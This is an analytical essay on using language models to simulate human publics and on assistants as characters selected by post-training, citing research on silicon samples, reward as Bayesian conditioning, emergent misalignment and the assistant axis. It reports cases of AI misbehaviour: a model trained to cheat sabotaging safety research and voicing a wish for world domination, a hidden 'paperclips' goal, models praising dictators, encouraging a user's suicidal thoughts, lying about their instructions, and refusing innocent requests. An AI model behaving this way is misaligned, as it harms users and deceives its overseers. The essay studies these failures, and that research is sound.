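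### Simulated survey samples

The technique comes from social science, where researchers wanted a cheap way to try out survey questions. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) wrote a short first-person description of each participant in large US election surveys, covering race, gender, age, ideology, party and a few other facts. They gave GPT-3 each description, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and recorded the probability GPT-3 assigned to each candidate. They called the simulated participants a silicon sample.

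The method also corrects for the fact that some kinds of people write more of the internet than others. If V is a vote and B is a person's background, then

p(V) = Σ p(V | B) × p(B),

with the sum running over backgrounds. A model's own p(B) reflects its training text, so Argyle and colleagues replaced it with the backgrounds in a representative survey. Suppose that 60% of older people and 40% of younger people support a candidate. If older people wrote 20% of the text but make up 40% of voters, the correction raises the candidate's predicted share from 44% to 48%. This only helps if the model is right about how each kind of person votes.

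| Election | Republican share in GPT-3's sample | Republican share in the survey | Individual votes matched | Votes matched among independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it did not cover the 2020 vote. But the descriptions included each person's party, and GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans in all three elections. Among independents in 2020, it did little better than chance. Much of its success therefore came from predicting that partisans would vote for their party.

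In another test, the simulated participants listed four words to describe each party. Readers judged 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to be written by humans, compared with 61.7% of the lists that humans had written. One simulated Democrat described Republicans as ignorant, racist, misogynist and homophobic. A faithful simulation of the public includes its hostility, which is useful for political science but much less desirable in an assistant.

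Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models with the US public and 60 groups within it on 1,498 questions from Pew surveys. For a question with N ordered answers, their score is

1 − W / (N − 1),

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale that responses would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Without a description of any group, the models differed from the public on most topics about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually helped a little, but people over 65 and widowed people were among those whose views the models reflected poorly.

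Models trained on human feedback tended to do worse. Across five ideological groups, the base models scored between 0.77 and 0.82, while text-davinci-003 scored between 0.66 and 0.72. It often gave only the dominant view of certain groups. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. All nine models are now long out of date, but later work has found the same contrast between base models and assistants.

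Part of that contrast may come from how the score is calculated. Suppose the public divides 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% over four answers. A model that always gives the third answer scores 0.77, while one that gives each answer equal probability scores 0.90 without using any information about the public. A base model could therefore score well partly because it spreads its probability over several answers.

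### Life stories instead of labels

In *User Simulation via Language Models*, a dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, Kang (2026) argues that researchers have mostly used the wrong kind of model to simulate people. They usually tell an assistant to play a role, then attribute its failures to language models in general. But developers train assistants to speak in one helpful voice, which suppresses the rude, vague and stubborn things that people say. Base models keep more of this variety because pretraining penalises a model for leaving out anything people write.

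For example, if 70% of people reply politely to a message and 30% rudely, a model that predicts this mixture has an average loss of 0.61 nats. A model that assigns a 99% probability to a polite reply has an average loss of 1.39 nats, mostly because it assigns only 1% to a rude one.

Kang tested this on real conversations. The base version of Qwen3-14B assigned a typical probability of 7.5% to the tokens that people wrote on Reddit. After further training, including reinforcement learning, this fell to 1.2%. For Mistral Small, another open model, it fell only from 9.3% to 7.4%, so the size of the drop varies a lot between models.

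In a travel-planning task, for example, people had a private list of wishes. When their conversation partner opened by asking how they were, a real participant said they were all right, and a base model did much the same. An assistant model playing the participant immediately asked for places with outdoor seating that were careful about COVID. On average, assistant models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

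A base model still needs to know whom to predict. Kang's method, called Anthology, uses life stories that a model has written itself.

1. A base model answers the request "Tell me about yourself" about 10,000 times, producing a different life story each time.
2. The researchers put each story in a prompt and ask its narrator's age, income and so on. They ask repeatedly, because the story may leave these facts open.
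3. They match each real survey participant to a story. The score for a match is the product of the probabilities that the narrator has each of the participant's traits. If a narrator answers as a woman 90% of the time and as someone over 65 60% of the time, the score for a woman over 65 is 0.54.
4. They add the participant's traits to the matched story and ask the survey questions one after another, keeping the earlier answers in the prompt.

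The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between simulated and real answers to a Pew survey about food and medicine, for two versions of Llama-3-70B. Lower is better.

| What the prompt contains | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A short biography listing traits | 0.254 | 0.462 |
| The same traits as questions and answers | 0.238 | 0.422 |
| A life story written to fit the traits | 0.244 | 0.461 |
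| The best-matching life story from the collection | 0.227 | 0.413 |

Every simulation is far from matching the public, since two random halves of the human sample differed by only 0.057. Choosing the base model made far more difference than adding a life story, which improved on the better list of traits by 0.011. Uncertainty alone probably doesn't explain the base model's lead, because in four of five comparisons the base model also came closer to matching the correlations between people's answers, which random guessing would not reproduce.

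The results for life stories are more mixed than Kang's claim that they consistently beat the other methods. With Mixtral, another base model, short biographies did better than matched stories on two of three surveys, with distances of 0.359 versus 0.392 and 0.237 versus 0.320. A badly matched story can also do worse than a list of traits alone, as happened with Llama when the researchers assigned stories to participants at random and the distance rose to 0.270.

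The evidence for longer stories is stronger. In a later version, a base model answers interview questions, and an assistant model rejects answers that contradict earlier ones or become irrelevant. These stories average about 2,500 tokens, five times the earlier length. In a separate analysis of the food and medicine survey with the base model Qwen2.5-72B, the distance was 0.047 with these interviews, 0.083 with the shorter stories and 0.078 with questions and answers about traits. In a test on political attitudes, rejecting inconsistent answers reduced the distance by 41% for simulated Democrats and 54% for simulated Republicans.

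Kang also reports that simulated partisans favoured their own side in games about sharing money, as real partisans do. Interviews did not help predict what particular individuals would do in such games, so a model may correctly predict the direction of a group's behaviour without predicting which members will behave that way.

### Caricatures and missing minorities

A label such as "Republican" can lead a model to predict what outsiders think Republicans are like. Kang tested for this by asking simulated partisans how they thought the other party saw them and their opponents. In this survey, real partisans exaggerated how extreme the other side's judgements were by about 1.1 to 1.2 points. Given only a list of traits, Llama 3.1 understated it by 0.8 to 1.5 points, while Qwen2.5 exaggerated it by 4.5 points for Republicans. With the long interviews, Qwen2.5's exaggeration fell to about 1.1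 points, close to the real figure.

Simulated groups can also be right on average but contain too little disagreement. In one of Kang's comparisons, GPT-4o read other models' notes on each life story, then reasoned about how the narrator would answer. The gap between how partisans rated their own party and how their opponents rated it was about 1.3 to 1.5 points, close to the 1.6 points among real people. But Cohen's d, which divides that gap by the spread of answers within the groups, was about 3.7 instead of 2.2. The simulated answers within each group therefore varied about half as much as the real ones.

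Halving the spread removes most of the people with unusual views. If answers follow a bell curve, about 16% of real people are more than one standard deviation more cautious than average. In a simulation with half the spread, only about 2% would be that cautious. A developer who asks a simulated public whether anyone objects to a plan would miss most of the objectors. The simulations of named individuals had the same weakness.

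Results also depend on how the prompt presents the facts. Kang compared short biographies with questions and answers that contained the same kinds of traits. On the food and medicine survey, Qwen2.5-72B had a distance of 0.208 with the biographies and 0.078 with the questions and answers, where lower is better. Mistral Small did better with the biographies, at 0.188 against 0.240. No format is safe to recommend in general, so a developer has to test each one against real answers.

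*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines what happens when researchers can choose among many such settings, and repeats part of the work by Argyle and colleagues using different settings. It also points out that half of a human sample predicts the other half imperfectly, and that silicon samples often did as well as the human halves. The freedom to choose is still a problem because if each of 20 prompts has an independent 5% chance of looking accurate by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A developer who wants a particular verdict could also keep rewording the prompt until the simulated public agrees.

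Newer models have not solved these problems. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a fast and a slow way of producing silicon samples with GPT-5.4. The fast way matched the human samples at least as well as the slow way and used less compute, but both still differed meaningfully from them.

Results cited in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) show that accuracy also varies widely with the subject. Maier and colleagues asked models to respond in their own words to ideas for personal-care products, then converted the responses to ratings. Across 57 surveys with 9,300 human responses, this method reproduced people's ranking of the products with about 90% of the reliability that people have when asked twice. On questions about right and wrong in a large European survey, however, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was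 −0.03 without the country's name in the prompt and 0.52 with it.

### One answer from many people

An assistant that can simulate a group perfectly still needs a rule for turning the group's views into one answer. Suppose it correctly predicts that 55 of 100 people are for a proposal and 45 are against it. If it gives the most likely answer, it always says "for". If it samples a single member, it says "against" 45% of the time. If it samples 11 members independently and follows the majority, it says "for" about 63% of the time, and with 101 members this rises to about 84%.

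They also differ in how they treat a dangerous action that only a few people would approve. The table gives the chance that the assistant approves each proposal.

| Rule | 55% of the group approve | 2% of the group approve |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest answer | 100% | 0% |
| Follow one sampled member | 55% | 2% |
| Follow the majority of 11 | 63% | About 3 in 100 million |
| Require all 11 to approve | 0.14% | Practically 0% |

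Sampling one member represents the group most faithfully, since each view appears in proportion to the number of members who hold it. But this method has an 87% chance of approving at least one of 100 dangerous requests. Requiring all members to agree prevents this but also blocks most ordinary proposals. A developer could use a majority vote for everyday questions and require unanimity for irreversible actions.

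The very small figure for the majority of 11 assumes independent errors. If a misleading prompt fools every member at once, 11 members are no safer than one.

If the assistant always gives the most likely answer, an error in the model's estimate can reverse the verdict when opinion is close. GPT-3's estimate for the 2020 election was off by six points. An error of that size could turn 55% support into 49%, and the assistant would always say "against". If the assistant instead follows the majority of 11 sampled answers, the same error lowers the chance of "for" from 63% to 47%. The verdict is less predictable, but the error affects it less.

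Voting can also produce answers that contradict each other. Suppose three simulated doctors agree that a patient should have an operation only if the diagnosis is certain and the operation is safe. One believes both conditions hold, another believes only that the diagnosis is certain, and the third believes only that the operation is safe. A majority says the diagnosis is certain and a majority says the operation is safe, but a majority opposes operating. An assistant that predicts the majority view on each question separately would give the patient a combination of answers that none of the doctors could defend.

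Most questions to an assistant also need a written reply, and a group rarely agrees on wording. The model could write one member's reply and have the others vote on it, or write several and let the group choose. Averaging the members' positions may produce something nobody wants, such as a small bridge in a town where half the people want a large one and half want none.

A simulated discussion could do better than a vote, because members can share what they know. Suppose each of 11 members has a 10% chance of knowing that two drugs are dangerous together. There is a 69% chance that at least one of them knows, but in a vote without discussion, the members who don't know would almost certainly outvote those who do. In a discussion, those who know could warn the others and persuade them.

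Simulating a panel's discussion requires the model to predict what each member thinks at the start, who would speak up and who would change their mind. Assistants are a poor choice for this because, according to Kang, simulated users built from them are too cooperative and too uniform. Eleven agreeable characters may reach a consensus that real people would not. Base models may argue more realistically, but Kang's conversation tests mostly measured the next message, and Kang lists focus groups and deliberation among the things that such measures do not capture well.

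### Juries with chosen members

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user of a classifier that detects toxic online comments choose whose predicted judgement counts. Developers usually have several people label each comment and train a model on the majority's label, which hides disagreement. In earlier work cited in the paper, taking account of labels from people outside the majority lowered a standard measure of accuracy from 0.95 to 0.73, where guessing scores 0.5.

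The system keeps each person's labels separate and learns to predict how that person would judge a new comment, as a film service predicts what each customer will like. The user then chooses the makeup of a jury, for instance six men and six women from several ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws juries that match this makeup, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of these averages as the verdict. It also shows which jurors dissented and can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

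Suppose 80% of a minority find a comment toxic, compared with 30% of everyone else. If the minority supplies 10% of the labels, 35% of the labels are "toxic" and the comment stays up. If the minority has half the seats on the jury, the model's predictions for each group are the same, but 55% of jurors object on average and the comment comes down.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. The proportion of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the dataset's implicit jury, and the proportion of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. The juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts a single combined label.

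These results show that the choice of people affects decisions, but not that the new decisions were better, since the participants disagreed about what counts as toxic. The task was also much narrower than an assistant's, because the system predicted ratings by people who had already labelled similar comments. A simulated jury for open questions would have to write its own answers, often on subjects its members had left no record of.

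Predicting individuals can show disagreement within a group, whereas asking a model what "women" or "older people" think treats each group as having one opinion. This advantage holds only if the predictions preserve that disagreement, which the flattened simulations did not.

### Whose judgement to predict

A large enough sample of the public can be more accurate than a single expert, even on a question with a correct answer. If one expert is right 80% of the time and members of the public are right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 members of the public is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. This calculation again assumes that people's errors are independent. If each person is right only 40% of the time, as may happen with a popular misconception, a majority of 11 is right only about 25% of the time, and adding more people lowers that figure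 further.

The case for experts is weaker when they disagree or when the question is about values. Gordon and colleagues cite work in which three professional fact-checkers all agreed on only half of the web pages they examined, so a panel still needs a rule for combining answers. Being able to estimate an operation's chance of success doesn't qualify a surgeon to decide how much risk a patient should accept. Expertise also doesn't guarantee good will, since experts in one field may share a financial interest or a professional prejudice.

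A representative public has a better claim to settle such questions, because an assistant with millions of users affects people who never chose its experts. A broad sample also makes it harder for a developer to pass off private opinions as neutral ones. But a simulated public is representative only to the extent that the model knows its members' views. Kang found that simulations were less faithful for older and conservative groups, probably because they write less of the text on the web. Including the right proportion of people over 65 helps little if the model gives them younger people's opinions.

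An accurate simulation of the public would also reproduce its prejudices. Santurkar and colleagues say that exactly matching the US population's opinions may not be desirable, and they treat their scores as a way to examine models, not as a target. A developer could remove racist answers from the simulation, but the developer, not the public, would then decide which answers to remove. The public in most of these studies is American, while many people who use an assistant are not.

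Simulating one accountable person avoids several of these problems. That person can agree to the role, explain an unclear answer, correct a bad prediction and withdraw. Their views are also more likely to be consistent than a series of majority votes. But simulations of named individuals are still inaccurate, and one person's blind spots would affect everyone who uses the assistant. Accountability also weakens as the number of answers grows. Someone who reviews one answer a minute for eight hours a day sees 480, which is about 0.05% of the total if the assistant gives a million answers a day. It seems unfair to blame that person for the rest.

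Consent is hardest to obtain for a simulated public. Kang argues that using invented life stories avoids burdening research participants and avoids the privacy problems of sharing real people's interviews, but warns that fair representation still has to be checked. This is a good argument for pilot studies, but an assistant that makes decisions on behalf of older people is different, because no older person agreed to let it speak for them and an invented character cannot object to how the developer uses its answers.

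Whether to simulate a sample of the public or a chosen panel should depend on the question. Experts are better to simulate for a question about a drug dose, and the people affected are better for one about what they may post online. A real person should approve any irreversible action, even though the assistant then no longer relies on prediction alone.

Someone has to decide which public or panel the model simulates, and at present that is usually the developer. Letting each user choose would respect their values, but Santurkar and colleagues warn that models fitted to their users could create echo chambers. A user who wanted help with a crime could also choose jurors who would approve of it. Gordon and colleagues rely on a well-intentioned person to compose the jury. Their tool finds the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. This lets such a person see how fragile the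 verdict is, but it would be just as useful to someone trying to rig the jury. If the public chose the panel, somebody would still have to decide who votes and how to count the votes. An existing institution, such as a legislature or a professional body, would have to settle this, and outsiders could check its choice only if developers published the panel's membership, the voting rule and the dissenting answers.

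## The assistants now in use as selected characters

Developers already choose whom a model predicts when they build an assistant, though they choose one character instead of a panel. The simplest method uses conditioning alone. Developers give a base model a conversation between a user and a helpful "Assistant" and let it write the Assistant's next reply. In an early version that Marks and colleagues describe, the prompt contained fourteen earlier conversations in which the Assistant behaved helpfully. The reference human is an invented character, so nobody can check the prediction against a real person's answers.

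Today's assistants also go through post-training, which is all the training after pretraining. Developers reinforce replies they like and discourage those they don't, often with reinforcement learning. The safety argument for predicting humans carries over only if the assistant still predicts a character after this training and that character behaves well.

### Why the character is an AI

A faithful prediction of a human assistant would claim to be human. The predicted human could pretend to be an AI, or a second model could edit the answers, changing "I see this in my own patients" to "doctors often see this in patients". But each remedy requires an unusual condition, which makes it more likely that the predicted author is an unsafe AI. Hubinger and colleagues add that an assistant that has to answer through a human character may be easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its safeguards.

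The law is another reason not to copy a person. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Under the Act as adopted, this duty was to start in August 2026.

Developers have mostly taken a more direct route and described a new character that is an AI. Anthropic, for example, has written a "constitution" for its assistant Claude, which Marks and colleagues call partly an attempt to create a new archetype. An invented AI can have traits that few people or fictional characters have, and that a copy of a real person would probably lack, such as being at ease with shutdown, doing without lasting memory and working alongside many copies of itself.

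This route goes against the 2023 advice to avoid predicting AIs, and it brings in whatever the training text contains about AI, including HAL 9000 and the Terminator. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", the standard example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, so the model probably learned it from the training text. Developers can add better examples of AI behaviour to that text, as Tice and colleagues did.

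The character still has human traits even when it is called an AI. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

### Reward as evidence

Korbak and Perez give the exact sense in which reward training can count as conditioning. If developers train a model on a reward with a KL penalty, the best possible result is

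p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Here y is an answer, p₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving it, r(y) is its reward, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The symbol ∝ means the right-hand side must still be scaled so that the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with p₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) in the role of the evidence, which was the dose in milligrams in the example of doctors and guessers.

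A base model might answer as a sincere helper 60% of the time and as a flatterer 40% of the time. Human raters might give the helper's answers a reward of 1.0 and the flatterer's 1.2.

| β | Factor by which training multiplies the flatterer's odds | Flatterer's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 83% |
| 0.01 | About 485 million | Almost 100% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row. With a strong penalty, it barely changes the mixture, but with a weak one, a slight preference for flattery makes flattery nearly certain. With no penalty, the best strategy is to give only the highest-reward answer. Korbak and Perez point out that this would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

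Hubinger and colleagues suggest making the evidence easier to interpret by asking raters how likely an answer is to have some property, such as honesty, and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. If raters give one answer a 90% chance of being honest and another a 30% chance, training with β at 1 triples the odds of the first answer over the second, the same update Bayes' rule would make on learning that the answer was honest. A weak penalty counts the same evidence many times. With β at 0.1, the odds change by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, as though ten independent raters had made the same judgement.

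*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof of the result for whole sequences of states that an agent passes through, not only for single answers. But the result describes an ideal distribution, which training may not reach and the network may be unable to represent. Korbak and Perez also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain some regularities in real experiments. Developers may get an effect similar to the penalty's by stopping training early, though the proof doesn't cover this. In experiments that Hubinger and colleagues cite, an explicit penalty gained no more true reward than stopping at the same distance from the original model.

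Fine-tuning a model on examples, without a reward, can give it much more evidence than fits in a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be mostly safe when the examples resemble pretraining text. They are more worried about examples that the model wrote or that developers selected for a high score, because no natural source would have produced that collection.

### What the reward leaves open

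Hubinger and colleagues use the name "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback only selects a condition on the pretrained model. They consider it plausible but uncertain. If it is true, developers can treat the reward like a prompt and try to choose a safe condition.

Developers would still have trouble knowing which condition they had chosen. Rewarding helpfulness could select either a very helpful AI or one that pretends to be helpful. More reward of the same kind doesn't separate the two, because characters that earn equal rewards keep their relative odds, just as honest and deceptive models do when they make the same predictions. If a sincere helper had a prior probability of 10% and a pretender 0.1%, and training eliminated everyone else, the pretender would end up with about 1%, ten times its prior, because it did as well in training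 as the helper. To tell them apart, developers need situations in which the two characters act differently and raters can see the difference.

The hypothesis could also be false. A model that predicts people has some machinery for working out how people pursue their goals. Reward training might repurpose that machinery to choose the model's own actions and discard the rest of the character. A trained model also has to store its condition in its parameters instead of reading it from a prompt. Describing a helpful and honest adviser might take more parameters than describing a simple goal and the ability to work out what earns reward. A model with that goal and ability would be a deceptive system like those in the debate on imitation. Mixing pretraining text into the reward training, or adding a KL penalty, could help the model stay a general predictor.

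Mode collapse is one known departure from ideal conditioning. The model settles on one type of high-reward answer and stops producing others that are just as good. For example, a model that learns to avoid harm may start refusing innocent requests. Mode collapse shouldn't happen under the formula, because equally rewarded answers keep their relative probabilities.

Mode collapse, in which a model gives only a few of the answers people give, arises partly because pretraining and approval penalise opposite mistakes. For example, people might answer a question in three ways, equally often. One model always gives the first answer, and another gives each answer 30% of the time and nonsense the remaining 10%. Pretraining would penalise the first model without limit, because it assigns zero probability to two answers that people give, but would penalise the second only slightly. Raters who approve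 of all three answers and reject nonsense would approve of everything the first model says but reject 10% of what the second says. Hubinger and colleagues think mode collapse might improve safety, since a model that spreads its probability widely will sometimes say things no human would. But it would hurt a developer who wants to simulate a varied public, which assistants already do poorly.

### The persona selection model

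Marks and colleagues apply the idea of conditioning to current assistants. According to their persona selection model, a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Users mostly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant from the network that simulates it, as one would distinguish Hamlet from Shakespeare.

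Developers can use this to predict what training will do. For each training example, they can ask what sort of character would answer the request that way, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. For example, if developers want an assistant to keep its instructions confidential, they could train it to say that it has no instructions or that it can't disclose them. The first answer is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect it to make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. The same reasoning would count against training an AI character to say it was human.

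Some of the evidence comes from behaviour, such as the blazer and the paperclips. Other evidence comes from how training generalises, because teaching a model a fact about a character can change how it plays that character. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin speaking German.

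The remaining evidence comes from inside the models. Researchers studying GPT-4o after harmful fine-tuning found a feature (a pattern in the network's activations) that strongly controlled its bad behaviour. On pretraining text, this feature was active for quotes from morally questionable characters. Features found in base models also tend to keep their meaning after post-training. Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find inherited features easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look more favourable than it is.

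Assistants also do things that no human character would. They have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed its answer twice on whether 3 + 5 = 8. Marks and colleagues attribute these errors to the limits of the network, just as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a chemist who does. This explanation is reasonable, but it could cover almost any odd behaviour, so odd behaviour alone can hardly refute the persona selection model.

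In a more informative test, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers one of two tasks depending on a coin toss. Heads means calculating the odds of a dice roll, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result. A pure predictor should give each side about the same chance, and across 50 versions of the test the base model typically did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued this message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text written in the user's voice.

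Marks and colleagues conclude that this is evidence against the extreme view that assistants are still pure predictors. The preferences might have spread from the Assistant to everything the network writes, or the network itself might have acquired them. Outside conversations, though, the models mostly write like base models. When researchers entered a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a programming file and completed that instead.

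### When a narrow lesson changes the whole character

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that spreads far beyond the narrow task on which developers fine-tuned a model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to unrelated questions. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 chosen in advance. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

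Conditioning offers a simple explanation. Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the author is malicious, and a malicious author is ten times as likely as an ordinary one to slip a vulnerability into code without being asked. One such example raises the probability to 9%, two to 50% and three to 91%. If the user has asked for insecure code, both kinds of author will supply it, so the probability stays at 1%.

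Anthropic found that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Marks and colleagues report that this desire disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked Claude to cheat. They compare the two cases to a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play. Developers use this method, which is called inoculation prompting.

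After 6,000 examples, an ideal predictor would be practically certain that the author was malicious, but the model gave misaligned answers to only a minority of questions. It may have inferred a character who is careless or only sometimes malicious, or the training may not have worked like Bayesian updating.

Nadaf looked for the harmful character in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, first with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and then with one describing the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. These differences shared a common component across four unrelated subjects. Removing this component from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run reduced misaligned answers from 27.7%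 to 0.0%, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

Removing the core also prevented the model from learning the narrow harmful task, so the intervention may have blocked more than a change of character. This weakens what otherwise looks like strong support for selection among existing characters. Nadaf studied only one model, which had already been post-trained. In Nadaf's runs with code, the educational version led to slightly more misaligned answers than the insecure one (4.5 to 8.0%, against 1.8 to 5.2%), the reverse of the original result.

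Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of such characters in pretraining text. In four open models, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening a single feature by hand made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers with the same content did. The persona selection model can explain this difference, because the Assistant gives the bad answers, so they are evidence about its character rather than that of a villain in a story.

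Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. Using the model's activations before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test questions was from the harmful training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They found no such pattern when they only told a model to act as an evil character. Rewriting the training data in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

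Different harmful datasets may not lead to the same character. The directions in activation space that separated good from bad behaviour were similar for medical and financial advice (0.77, where 1 is identical) but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

These findings are evidence against a single evil character that takes over everywhere. They fit better with a predictor that learns who speaks in which kind of conversation, since it would produce the bad adviser mainly in conversations that resemble the training examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise describe the misalignment as broad but uneven, and could partly predict it from the model's activations before fine-tuning.

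A bad character is harder to find when it appears only in some contexts. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which three supposed remedies (inoculation prompting, diluting the harmful data, and later fine-tuning on harmless examples) hid emergent misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts resembling the training data. A developer who tests only ordinary questions could therefore wrongly conclude that the Assistant is safe in all conversations.

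### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried to locate the Assistant among the characters a model can play. They told three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to ghost and trickster, and had them answer 240 questions under five instructions for each role. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main ways the roles differed.

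In every model, the roles differed most along a range from fantastical characters to sober professionals. Each model's default behaviour lay almost at the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the line from the average of all the roles to this default. Pushing a model along this axis, away from the Assistant, made it more likely to adopt another identity. When playing an economist, Qwen 3 32B normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but after a push it said it had been born in São Paulo.

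To see whether post-training had created the axis, they applied it to two base models. When they pushed the models towards the Assistant end and had them complete the sentence "My job is to", the completions more often described therapists, consultants and similar helpers. The Assistant therefore seems to have come largely from helpful human characters that the base models could already portray, with its identity as an AI added later.

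Post-training doesn't hold the model firmly in this position. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The assistants stayed near their default when the conversation was about coding or writing, but drifted away when it resembled therapy or dealt with the nature of AI. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. The assistant's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, which explained between 53% and 77% of the variation.

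This drift can occur even when a predictor is working correctly, because each message is new evidence about what kind of text it is continuing. A strange conversation may lead it to predict an equally strange character. Conditioning an assistant once, during training, cannot guarantee which character it will predict after an hour of such conversation.

Users can also supply the evidence deliberately. In tests, models prompted to play characters likely to help with harmful requests gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without those prompts.

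Lu and colleagues reduced harmful answers to such prompts by nearly 60% with a method they call activation capping, which sets a minimum for the model's position on the axis and raises the position to that minimum whenever it falls below. Capping did not lower scores for instruction following, knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence in the two models they tested. But the axis measures how much a character resembles the Assistant, not how good it is. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, though the demon led to more harmful answers. If post-training had selected a bad Assistant, capping would keep the model close to that character.

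### Goals that belong to no character

The main opposing view is that heavy reinforcement learning gives a model goals of its own. Programs that started as random networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human games, so their pursuit of victory cannot come from a simulated person. Marks and colleagues accept that a language model could develop goals in a similar way, and that more post-training gives it more opportunity to do so.

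They give two reasons to expect that it mostly hasn't. One is that post-training may mainly bring out abilities the model already has. The evidence for this is mixed. Language models have struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes in post-training, but small models seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. The other reason is that training would tend to reuse a model's existing ability to simulate people with all kinds of goals, since this is an easy way for the model to behave as developers want. This reason is weaker if developers train models on tasks that no human character would do, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data.

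A goal could also arise from how the network chooses between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the assistant misleads the user although neither character is lying. An assistant trained to keep users engaged could similarly try one character after another until the user stays, even if none of them has that aim, so examining each character's honesty would not uncover the problem.

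Post-training grew substantially in 2025. Marks and colleagues say they have not intuitively found that the persona selection model became a worse guide to behaviour over that year. This is an informed impression from researchers who work with the models at Anthropic, not a measurement. They also expect post-training to keep growing.

Newer experiments give only indirect evidence on the question. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that personas in the prompt affect models much less when the models are trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers than when they are trained on examples. Such training might make characters less important to how the model works, or it might fix one character more firmly. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) finds that models choose goals differently from people when they direct their own learning,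 and that telling them to act as human participants helps little. A model can choose unusual practice goals without having a hidden aim, so this mismatch with human behaviour does not establish one.

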